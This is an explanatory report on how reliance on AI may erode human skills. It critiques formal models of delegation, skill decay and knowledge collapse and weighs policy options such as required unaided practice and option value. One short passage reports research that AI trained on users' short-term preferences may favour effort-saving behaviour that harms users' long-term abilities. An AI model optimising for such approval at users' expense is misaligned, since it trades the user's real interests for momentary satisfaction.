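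dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The rest of the equation represents social pressure, where D̄ is the average share people delegate and δ is how strongly others' delegation influences them. Both parts contain D(1 − D), so delegation changes slowly when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

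Together, the equations can produce a vicious circle. People who delegate more get less practice, so their skill falls further behind the AI's, which gives them more reason to delegate.

The model has two states that can be stable, meaning that people return to them after a small disturbance. These are full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. The dependent state is always stable, but the skilled state is stable only while K is below 1. If K is 0.9, somebody with a skill of 0.95 who delegates almost nothing will drift towards the skilled state, whereas somebody who starts at 0.6 and delegates a tenth of the work will drift towards dependence.

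To find a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, with some random variation between them, at each of fifty values of K. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. When they changed other settings, the threshold moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. The "paradox" in their title is that a small improvement in the AI can cause a collapse in human skill.

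The threshold depends partly on the simulated people's initial skill and how much they delegate at the start. They begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. When Park and colleagues solved the equations for people who start at 0.95 and delegate 2%, skill stayed near 1 for every value of K below 1. The simulations also include a setting for the range of tasks the AI can do, but neither equation contains it.

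### Does the evidence support the model?

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model and say that current evidence supports only the rates of forgetting. Even this seems too strong, because they calculated each rate from one figure for decline over one period. Such a calculation gives a rate whether or not the model is right, so it does not test the model.

The model's figures are also doubtful. For education, it uses the 17% gap from the school mathematics trial, so it counts a failure to acquire a skill as deskilling. For medicine, it uses the drop in polyp detection in Poland, which may have had causes other than lost skill.

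In a study of navigation, Dahmani and Bohbot found a correlation of −0.68 between use of satellite navigation and change in spatial memory over three years. Park and colleagues convert this correlation into a decline of about 30%. But a correlation measures how consistently two things vary together, not the size of the decline. The same −0.68 could appear if the heaviest users had lost 3% of their spatial memory or 60%.

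The estimate that pilots lost 38% of their skill over 20 years is based on a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness. The justification given is that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the share who fail depends on the pass mark. If many pilots had slipped from just above it to just below, the failure rate would be high even though the average loss of skill was small.

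The model's largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three adjustable numbers, and with internet access representing delegation, the model closely fits 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But having internet access is very different from having a machine do one's mathematics, and schools changed in many other ways over those years. The data also end before students had ChatGPT. Park and colleagues accept that the fit does not establish a cause.

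It is equally hard to say where today's AI stands on the model's scale. Park and colleagues divide AI scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by the scores of human experts. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. Park and colleagues warn that such scores may overstate what AI can do in real work. The results for medicine are also a good reason not to treat exam scores as K. Both systems already score 1 there, a level at which the model has no stable skilled state, which would imply that every doctor with access to GPT-4 is on the way to losing all medical skill.

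The most serious problem is with Park and colleagues' claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. They calculate that climbing from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time, but solving their first equation with no delegation gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 matches 1/(αε), which assumes people keep learning at a beginner's pace, whereas in the equation they learn faster as they improve.

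The paper's sensitivity test supports the lower figure. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cut recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.0, and both results are far below 2,000. At the simulation rates, people who delegate everything take about 146 units to fall from a skill of 0.8 to 0.01 and about 105 units without AI to climb back, so recovery is faster than loss. If one unit is a month, recovering from ten years of complete delegation would take about eight years rather than centuries, which is still far too long for a hospital in an outage.

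The second equation makes the dependent state hard to leave. People in the model could relearn the skill in a reasonable time, but they never start because they have no reason to practise while the AI remains available and outperforms them.

The model is more useful as a reminder of what makes relearning possible. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.25 for an individual who has lost a skill and 0.01 for an institution that has. They recommend keeping it above about 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. At 0.10, the first equation gives a recovery time of about 43 units, which is much closer to the individual's 28 than to the institution's 78. But the model holds ε constant while skill declines. In the Fogbank case, the capacity to relearn also shrank as staff retired and the government dismantled the plant. A model of lock-in ought to include that process, which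 is also missing from this model's simulation of required practice.

### A model in which AI can also help

Park, Kim and Han do not include learning from AI in their equations. They explain the mathematics tutor's lack of harm in the school trial by less delegation, but less delegation can only reduce a loss of skill. It could not explain why trainee endoscopists might learn to recognise polyps better with software that points them out.

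Jolakoski and colleagues model two broad abilities, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other, because people use reasoning to gain knowledge and use knowledge when they reason. In the model, AI can strengthen or weaken these links, which leaves open whether it helps or harms. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is somewhat larger, knowledge rises while reasoning declines. Once the help is about 1.9 times the harm, both rise, because the additional knowledge supports reasoning.

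This model also has a tipping point, but only under some settings, such as when AI's full effect would more than cancel the contribution that reasoning normally makes to knowledge. Past that point, people can no longer keep both abilities at a steady level. With weaker effects, both abilities decline without a sudden collapse, at least over the range of AI ability that Jolakoski and colleagues examined.

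The sizes of AI's effects in the model are assumptions chosen to explore what could happen, not estimates from data. The model is also about general mental abilities, so it is little help in judging whether a particular hospital could do without its software. It is useful for showing that a sharp threshold follows from particular assumptions about how AI affects learning. Researchers would have to test those assumptions before a government could base a rule on any threshold.

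Both papers raise the possibility of an early warning. A system close to a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so a regulator might in principle watch whether people take longer to regain their skill after each period of heavy AI use. Jolakoski and colleagues caution that their model leaves out differences between people and random variation, which any practical monitoring would have to handle. For now, a regulator would learn more by checking directly who can still do the work and with what tools.

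### Signs that dependence is becoming entrenched

An inspector could check most of the following signs in an ordinary visit. Several match what the NNSA found when it tried to restart production of Fogbank.

| Sign | What an inspector could check | What recovery would require |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work unaided | When each person last completed the whole task with the AI off | Practice, if people who once had the skill are still there |
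| Training routes have closed | Whether any recent trainee learned the task without AI, and who taught them | A teacher, possibly from abroad, and a full period of training |
| Junior posts have gone | Whether newcomers still handle simple cases themselves | New posts, and years for people in them to gain experience |
| Equipment has no manual controls | Whether staff can turn the AI off and finish the task on the same machine | Modified or new equipment |
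| Instructions are missing or out of date | Whether a newcomer can follow the written procedure for working without AI | Somebody who remembers, or trial and error |
| Schedules depend on the AI's speed | How many patients the department could treat without it | More staff, or fewer patients |

The number of people who can still do the work matters most, and their ages matter almost as much. One competent teacher can train others, but if the last one retires, the department must find a replacement elsewhere. Its results won't show the loss while the software works.

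Equipment deserves attention early, even though it comes late in the process. A doctor can turn off polyp-detecting software and keep using the same camera. In other work, a supplier may stop selling a version of a machine that people can operate by hand, and a buyer may not notice because nobody was using the manual controls. Keeping those controls would probably cost little when the organisation orders the machine, but adding them later could mean replacing it.

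None of these signs shows that a loss is harmful, since training also ends for skills that society no longer needs. Good answers don't prove that a skill survives either, because a doctor may switch the software off every week and still search badly. To find out, an inspector would have to watch people work without the AI and count what they miss.

Managers' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. According to GAO, the NNSA's review of an earlier warhead project lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. The agency made the same assumption in 2000 when it shelved the substitute for Fogbank. Seven years later, its production line could not make usable material, and it had to restart work on the substitute.

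## Why might people and firms fail to preserve skills themselves?

A firm may fail to preserve a skill it depends on because whoever decides how much AI to use often gets the savings at once, while the harm falls years later on someone else, such as the worker, another employer or the public. Economists have described several ways this could happen, mostly in mathematical models with little direct evidence behind them. The models help identify where incentives to preserve skills are weak, but they are a poor guide to how large the losses would be.

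### Managers with short horizons

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a job in which somebody chooses how much of the work to hand to AI. Output at any moment is:

output = (1 − u)S + (A + BS − Cu)u

Here u is the share of the work handed over to AI, and S is the worker's skill, measured as output without AI. A is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and B is how much more it adds when the user is skilled. C represents the declining benefit of handing over each further task, since people delegate the easiest ones first.

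A person's skill gradually moves towards a level set by the share of work they still do alone. Someone who delegates half the job ends up with half their potential skill.

Suppose a fully skilled analyst produces 100 units of output a year, and the AI helps novices and experts equally. With a moderately useful AI and settings that Caosun and Aral use for one of their charts, the best choice is to delegate an eighth of the work to the AI. According to the model's equations, output rises at once to about 111, falls below 100 after about seven years, and settles at about 98. Someone who discounts the future by 10% a year would choose this even if they knew what was coming, because the early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. Warning managers about deskilling may therefore change very little.

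In Caosun and Aral's model, workers who set their own AI use are never worse off over a whole career than they would have been without AI. They can be worse off when a manager with a shorter horizon decides for them, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. In their illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years delegates 26% of the work to AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would delegate 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's policy, compared with 0.86 under the worker's own.

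The worker in this illustration narrowly avoids the trap. Solving the model with the same figures gives a career output, discounted at the worker's own rate, about 0.7% higher than with no AI. But that counts only output in the current job. If being skilled also helps the worker elsewhere, for example in finding another employer, and that benefit is worth at least about 4% of full output, the worker is worse off than with no AI.

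Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five types. Their examples are suggestions rather than measured results, and the same job can move between types if the firm uses AI differently.

| How the firm uses AI | Example | Worker's skill in the long run | Long-run output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Plumbing, complex negotiations | Kept | Same |
| For part of the work | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting | Reduced | Lower |
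| For part of the work | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | Reduced | Higher |
| For all of it | Customer service scripts | Lost | Lower |
| For all of it | Data entry, standard letters | Lost | Higher |

The last column assumes that the AI is always running, so diagnostic AI counts as a success even though doctors become less able to work without it. A hospital could gain output for years and still be locked in. But recovery in the model is fairly easy. People who stop using AI regain half of their lost skill in about 2.3 years, without needing anyone to teach them.

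Novices are particularly at risk when the AI largely replaces judgment. They gain most from the tool, so they use it most, learn less and then need it more. Experienced colleagues gain little from it, so they keep practising and improve. In this version of the model, the skill gap between the two groups can become permanent, and a slightly more impatient manager can push a worker from the improving group into the declining one. One warning sign is that juniors use a tool much more than experienced staff for the same task.

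Several remedies follow from the model. Firms could test people without AI, because short-run output rises whether or not a use of AI is harmful. They could schedule practice without AI and delay juniors' access to it until they have learned the basics. They could also tie managers' bonuses to how skilled their staff are several years later, or redesign the work so that, for example, junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. All of these reduce output now, so a manager focused on the short term would avoid them.

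This model, like Park, Kim and Han's, leaves out AI that teaches its users. Testing the model's account of managers would be more informative than further modelling, whatever the result. Caosun and Aral propose giving some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses based on several years' results, then comparing how much AI their staff use and how well those staff work without it.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to a firm's whole intake of junior staff. In every version of its model without apprenticeships, the wage savings a manager sees are more than ten times the measurable costs of losing the juniors, after discounting both. The manager's accounts are correct, but they leave out the firm's later shortage of senior staff.

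### Training that benefits other employers

Even a patient firm may underinvest in training if its staff take their skills to other employers. Suppose training a doctor costs a hospital 100 and yields 150 over the doctor's career. If half of that yield goes to later employers (the training spillover), the hospital gets back only 75 and won't pay for the training, even though society would have gained a net 50.

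The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why this need not prevent training. In a fully competitive labour market, employers would have to raise the doctor's wages by the full 150 that the skill was worth. The doctor could then profitably pay for the training, usually by accepting low pay while learning. Benefits spill over to later employers when they can pay skilled staff less than those staff produce. Trainees may also be unable to live on the low pay, or to borrow.

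In the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke examined labour markets in which workers cannot easily change jobs. Employers there keep some of the return to general skills, so they pay for some training, but still too little. Caosun and Aral apply this to AI and point out that the obstacles that make employers willing to train also give workers less reason to protect their skills, because fewer other employers are available to hire them. A software engineer in a city with many employers will resist work that erodes the ability to get another job, but an engineer in a company town has less reason to object. Making it easier to change jobs could therefore encourage workers to preserve their skills while discouraging firms from teaching them.

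These economists' explanations for why firms train too little don't depend on AI, but AI could make the problem worse by removing the work that used to pay for training. Suppose the trainee doctor does routine work worth 80 while learning. Training then costs the hospital only 20, so a return of 75 makes it worthwhile. If software takes over the routine work at almost no cost, the hospital no longer needs the trainee for it and bears the full cost of 100. It stops training, although the skill is worth as much as before. A training subsidy of a little over 25 would change its decision, though the government would need to tell which training would not have happened anyway.

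### Is entry-level hiring falling because of AI?

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because they developed judgment over their careers. It also argues that forecasts of AI-driven productivity wrongly assume new experts will replace them on schedule. If firms have begun to act like the hospital in the example, we would expect them to be hiring fewer juniors.

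Some American data fit this. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from before and after ChatGPT's release to study the occupations most exposed to AI. They reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in those occupations, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. They controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so a general downturn at technology companies does not easily explain the fall. Also in 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment declined at firms adopting generative AI compared with other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors.

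Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Junior programmers were exposed to all three changes. Firms already planning to employ fewer juniors may also be keener to adopt AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to official employment records in eleven occupations exposed to AI and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. This is evidence against large effects across the workforce, but it is weaker evidence about young people whom firms never hired.

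The cause matters because a fall in junior hiring due to high interest rates should reverse when borrowing becomes cheaper, while a fall due to AI doing the junior work probably would not. The American findings justify watching junior hiring closely, but not concluding that professions are already running out of future experts. Steady hiring would not show that juniors are learning the job either, since a firm could keep recruiting them and let AI do all the work that would have taught them.

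### Knowledge that everybody draws on

A person who works through a problem may produce knowledge that is useful to others. A programmer who fixes an unusual fault gets a working program, and a written explanation of the fix helps anyone who later runs into the same fault. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives each person the answer to their problem, so that fewer people do the work that produces shared knowledge.

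The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease progresses, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Studying produces both, but people study mainly for the benefit to their own case. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that nobody takes it into account. People have less reason to study when AI advises them on their particular case, and more reason to study when the stock of general knowledge is larger.

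General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. In the model, its accuracy in the next period is:

next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + N))

X is how accurate general knowledge is now, N is how much everyone's studying adds to it, and D is how much the world changes. Suppose D is 1 and both X and N are 0.5. X then stays at 0.5, because studying just keeps up with change. If AI leads people to study half as much, N falls to 0.25 and the next X is about 0.43. If studying stayed at that lower level, X would keep falling but level off at about 0.39.

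The loss of general knowledge can become a collapse because poorer general knowledge makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less. Whether this happens depends on how strongly they respond to the lower reward. In the model, some general knowledge survives better AI if the elasticity is below 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for studying reduces studying by less than about 4%. If the elasticity is higher, knowledge can fall past a point of no return, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis is purely theoretical, and they do not estimate this elasticity for any profession.

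They derive a two-phase policy. The government would first suspend AI advice about particular cases until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy at the level that gives the best long-run result. It could skip the suspension if enough knowledge remained at the start. If too little remained, suspending AI would not bring the knowledge back.

This would be a drastic step to take based on a model. A cap on accuracy means deliberately giving some patients worse advice. The suspension seems to do little harm partly because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the harm done during any temporary ban doesn't affect the average. They also assume that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption would fail if a doctor could safely follow the AI's instructions without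 understanding the disease, at least while the AI was working.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real professions have older members who learned before AI and still teach, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results about stability. They would at least slow a decline in skills, but if the young stopped learning from them, the protection would last only until the older members retired.

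The same model also includes less drastic remedies. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help, because each person's effort then benefits more people. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, adds that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it, because people cannot easily cut back on studying. This supports keeping training requirements more than it supports making AI less accurate.

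AI can also produce general knowledge, such as in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In an extension of the model, an independent supply of such knowledge prevents a total collapse, but more accurate advice still leaves people knowing less than they otherwise would. The evidence outside the model is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies linking ChatGPT to less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and parts of Wikipedia. Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge, because people may have stopped asking questions that others had already answered.

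### Lower output with nobody else to blame

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find that better AI can reduce average output even if nobody's choices affect anyone else. In their model, output depends on skill, effort and AI together, and people stop adding effort once more of it isn't worth the trouble.

In the simplest version, output is the sum of a person's skill, the AI's contribution and the person's effort. Suppose people stop at a total of 10. Someone with a skill of 4 and an AI worth 3 makes an effort of 3. If the AI improves to 5, the same person makes an effort of 1, so output stays at 10 while practice falls by two-thirds. A colleague with a skill of 6 produces more, reaching 11 with no effort. As people practise less, however, fewer of them reach or stay at 6. Better AI never lowers output at a given level of skill, but average output can fall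 because more people end up at the lower levels.

This happens only when skills fade fairly quickly. Aouad and colleagues think this is unlikely for foundational skills, which people barely forget, and more likely for recent or advanced ones, such as using a new programming package. They also show that an unreliable AI can reduce output even when people lose no skill. If the AI performs better when it works but fails just as often, people put in less effort beforehand and produce less each time it fails.

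People whose output falls have also saved themselves some work, so they are not always worse off. Aouad and colleagues report that similar results can appear when they weigh effort against output, and that most of their findings hold for people who look ahead. Still, a government has less reason to intervene when people reduce only their own output than when a hospital's choices endanger its patients.

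### What AI developers are rewarded for

Employers can preserve skills more easily if their software helps, but developers have little reason to build such software. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), people's short-term preferences often favour AI behaviour that saves effort, finishes work faster or makes them feel capable. These preferences are a poor guide to whether users become more or less able over time. A developer who trains a model on such feedback may therefore unintentionally make it worse for users' skills.

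In Lambiotte's model, a period of low AI prices can leave a population relying on AI even after prices return to their old level, because people have lost skill in the meantime. Price competition for users could therefore have lasting effects, whether or not developers intend them.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, give five reasons why developers and AI researchers neglect deskilling:

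- Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- They also favour work that makes their products more useful, trusted and comfortable to use, and there is no obvious profit in encouraging people to use AI less.
- A violent image is easy to identify, whereas a gradual loss of skill is not.
- Researchers choose problems on which they can make quick progress, and measuring lost skill may require following users across many conversations.
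- Universities tend to follow the industry's research agenda because companies have the money, computing power and much of the talent.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception, but their count of published work is firmer. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognitive or mental health. Two of those were about addiction and none were about deskilling. More than 2,000 papers that year were about AI safety. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and much research on lost skill appears in medical or economics journals. Even so, missed keywords can't easily explain such a large gap, which suggests that the people who design AI systems pay very little attention to the problem.

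### Who would preserve skills anyway?

These incentives are weaker for some employers than for others. If the doctor in the training example stayed long enough for the hospital to receive 80% of the yield, the hospital would get back 120 on the 100 it spent and would train the doctor without a subsidy. Employers whose staff stay for decades should therefore need less encouragement than those whose staff leave after two years.

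Firms may also spend too little on preserving skills when they aren't liable for all the damage an outage causes. Suppose a power company expects one serious AI outage every ten years, at a cost of $20 million. If it had to pay for all the damage, it should be willing to spend up to $2 million a year on staff and procedures that would prevent the loss. If its customers bore nine-tenths of the cost, that would fall to $200,000. Making the company liable for its customers' losses would restore much of the incentive without anyone prescribing how its staff should practise. Liability works less well for rare failures, because managers may leave before one happens. In this example, a manager who stays three years has about a 73% chance of leaving before an outage.

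Markets may also reward people who keep their skills. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) includes a crowding effect, in which AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people produce it. This raises the relative value of working without AI and can outweigh the tendency of people to depend more on AI as they lose skill. The effect seems more likely to protect the skills of novelists than those of endoscopists, because distinctiveness matters less in medical procedures than in fiction.

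Governments have short horizons too. In the analyst example, output stays above its old level for about seven years, which is longer than most governments go between elections. A minister who required unaided practice would be responsible for the lost output, and a successor would get the credit for the skills. Practice at the Fogbank pilot plant lapsed once the money went to other programmes, and a government that funded reserve skills could easily let those skills lapse too in a year without outages.

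## Should a government act before the harm is proven, and for which skills?

A government can justify a cheap measure against AI lock-in before harm is proven if it has some reason to believe that the measure works and that the skill it protects would be hard to rebuild. Most skills don't meet these conditions. The most likely to meet them are skills that people would need soon after an AI failure and skills that newcomers must learn before they can judge an AI's answers.

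Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) is a current statement of the case for acting early. The essay accepts that the threat is uncertain and argues from cost. Protecting the training of experts is cheap now, but repairing it in 20 years would be expensive, partly because few people would still know how. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Dependence costs more to reverse as it becomes entrenched.
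- Proof of harm arrives only after much of the entrenchment has happened.
- Early measures are cheap.
- A government should therefore act now.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because people could make much the same argument about almost any new technology, including those that turn out to be harmless. A government also needs some idea of how likely the harm is and how much of it the measure would prevent.

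### Why reversal becomes more expensive

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known explanation of how people get stuck with a technology. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he studied increasing returns, which exist when a technology becomes more rewarding to use as more people adopt it. His simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers keep left, a small payment won't persuade anyone to keep right, even if keeping right would have been better for everyone.

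Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) developed the idea further, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a numerical example from it. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 0.3. Each new user chooses A, although B would be worth more than A after the same number of adoptions, once that number passed 30.

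Suppose a government wants newcomers to choose B and pays each of them the difference. If it starts at once, it must pay 20 people a total of 63 before B can attract users by itself. If it waits until 50 people have adopted A, it must pay 37 people a total of about 207. The delay more than triples the cost. If the government stops paying before B can attract users by itself, it has wasted its money.

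Working without AI could become harder in a similar way, even though it is not a rival product. As more hospitals buy polyp-detecting software, manufacturers design equipment around it and fewer doctors can teach trainees to search without it. Each year it gets harder for a hospital to keep doctors who can work without the software, whatever the hospital itself does. Nobody has measured how fast this difficulty grows in any profession.

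The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck in this way. As Puffert explains, they argue that if people can foresee that B will be better, its supplier can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also cite research that puts the advantage of the Dvorak keyboard, a supposedly superior rival to the standard QWERTY layout, at no more than 2 to 6 percent, which would mean that people stuck with QWERTY have lost very little.

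Their argument about suppliers is weaker when applied to human skill, because nobody owns the ability to work without AI, so nobody can profit as its owner by promoting it across a profession. Their argument about keyboards is a bigger problem for advocates of early action, because dependence can be extremely hard to reverse and still do little harm.

### Why proof may come too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but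 it could not have predicted the air pollution. By the time it could measure the pollution, cars had become hard to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political reason to act early. By the time people understand a technology's risks, the technology has supporters who benefit from keeping it. For polyp-detecting software, these would include managers who have built its savings into their budgets.

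Evidence about colonoscopy has come slowly. The Polish centres introduced their software in late 2021, but the results from Poland appeared only in 2025 and those from Norway in 2026. Trainees who started when the software was introduced could have used it for more than three years before either result appeared.

But evidence of lasting harm would also be missing if AI caused none. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and contrasts it with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. The dilemma explains why a government might have to decide without proof, but it gives no reason to think the harm is likely.

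Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should suppress new technologies. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. A hospital that buys the software but keeps testing its doctors without it can still correct its decision. If it also closes its training programme and stops testing, it may not discover its mistake until an outage.

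Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money. To decide how much to spend, someone must predict how likely and how serious the mistakes are, which Collingridge thought impossible for a new technology. Croy replies that people are rarely so ignorant. Someone in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Likewise, decades of experience with autopilots help to predict what happens to people who supervise machines, but they are less useful for predicting what happens to students who write essays with a chatbot.

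### When early action pays for itself

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an early measure costs 1 and that repairing the loss of a skill later would cost 10, including the harm done in the meantime. If the measure avoids half of that cost, it saves 5 when the skill would otherwise have disappeared and nothing when it would not. Acting early is therefore worthwhile if the probability of losing the skill without the measure is above 20%, because 20% of 5 is 1.

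More generally, early action pays when:

probability of harm > cost of measure ÷ (share of harm prevented × cost of late repair)

| Situation | Cost of measure | Cost of late repair | Share of harm prevented | Early action pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| The measure rarely works | 1 | 10 | 10% | Never pays |
| The loss is fairly easy to reverse | 1 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
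| The loss is very easy to reverse | 1 | 2 | 50% | Never pays |
| The loss would be a disaster | 1 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| The measure costs 1 every year for 20 years | 20 | 10 | 50% | Never pays |

A measure that rarely works is a poor choice even if the harm is certain. Research on whether required practice preserves a skill may therefore be as useful to a government as research on whether AI erodes that skill, but there is much less of the first kind.

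How easily the harm can be reversed matters just as much. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers and in principle the easiest to correct, by restoring the lost practice. This suggests that experienced doctors could regain their skills fairly easily, as long as someone is testing them. Trainees who never learned the skill are likely to need more help, so early action is easier to justify for them, but only where there is some sign that they are learning less.

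The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that early measures are cheap. The Brookings essay gives no figure for the cost of acting now, but it describes the necessary investment in teacher training as substantial. Unaided practice takes staff time every year, while manual controls on a new machine may be a modest one-time expense. Discounting also weakens the case for acting early. At 3% a year, a repair bill of 10 due in 20 years is worth about 5.5 today, which raises the threshold in the starting example from 20% to 36%.

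Nobody can say with confidence whether the real probability for a given profession is above or below 20%. The calculation is still useful because it shows that anyone who wants to require practice every year must believe either that it works well and costs little, or that losing the skill would be a disaster.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

The calculation compares acting now with not acting until the damage is done. A government could also wait a few years for better evidence and then decide. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a way to think about such choices, using the example of whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but one who develops it cannot restore it. If the planner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an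 additional benefit, which economists call option value:

option value = expected value of choosing after learning more − value of the best plan made now

Both terms assume the land is still undeveloped when the later decision is made. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case, a tract in Mexico where a wild relative of maize grows. The expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the tract and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value is still about $0.33 billion, because the wild plant might turn out to be extremely useful to farmers. So the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefit of development exceeds that of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

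Option value is one consideration among several. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher pointing out that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

Option value can also support opposite policies on AI. It favours preserving a profession's skill, because letting the skill disappear closes an option. But a rule to preserve it can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a doctor practising without the software misses a cancer. The choice depends on how much would still be possible after a delay.

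The starting example illustrates this. In it, the probability of harm is 30%, and a study will settle the question in three years. The net benefits below are relative to never acting and exclude any harm during the three years.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Impose the measure everywhere now | 0.5 |
| Wait, if the measure would still prevent half the harm | 1.2 |
| Wait, if the measure would then prevent only a fifth of the harm | 0.3 |
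| Spend 0.2 on keeping the skill alive in a few hospitals, so that a later measure still prevents half | 1.0 |

Waiting is better than acting everywhere immediately if the later measure would prevent more than about 27% of the harm. If entrenchment would reduce that share below the threshold, keeping a small reserve of skilled people is better than either option, provided the reserve keeps the later measure effective. These figures support preserving the skill in a small reserve while researchers find out whether everybody needs it.

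According to Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper, the case for some development is stronger if people can learn about it only by starting it. A planner can study wild plants without building on the land, but may have to drill to find out whether there is oil beneath it. AI resembles the oil example because researchers can't measure how it affects doctors' skills unless some doctors use it, but they don't need every doctor to use it. The Norwegian study followed only 13 doctors. A trial of training would also need a comparison group who learned without the software, and there would be no such group if every hospital adopted it at once.

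### Objections to acting early

**Early rules may protect the wrong skills.** *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people may be right to always hand over a narrow task if that leaves them more capacity for judgment. They might lose a technical skill but strengthen a more valuable one. A law written today could therefore require doctors to practice a skill that medicine no longer needs. Pilot programs and review dates help because a regulator can drop a skill from the list of protected skills when the evidence changes. They help less with slow effects, since a two-year pilot cannot show which lost skills a profession will need in 20 years.

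**Rules may delay useful AI.** If the software saves lives, each month of delay means some people die who could have been saved. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, but expansion risks irreversible damage and waiting postpones the benefits. The paper finds that limiting how fast the technology can grow, and adjusting that limit as people learn more, gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

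A government worried only about skills could instead limit how fast a profession closes its training in unaided work. A hospital could install AI software tomorrow and still teach trainees to work without it, so patients would not have to wait. Other measures would cause delay, such as requiring a developer to prove that its product preserves skill before selling it. That proof takes years, so a government should demand it only where the possible harm is very large.

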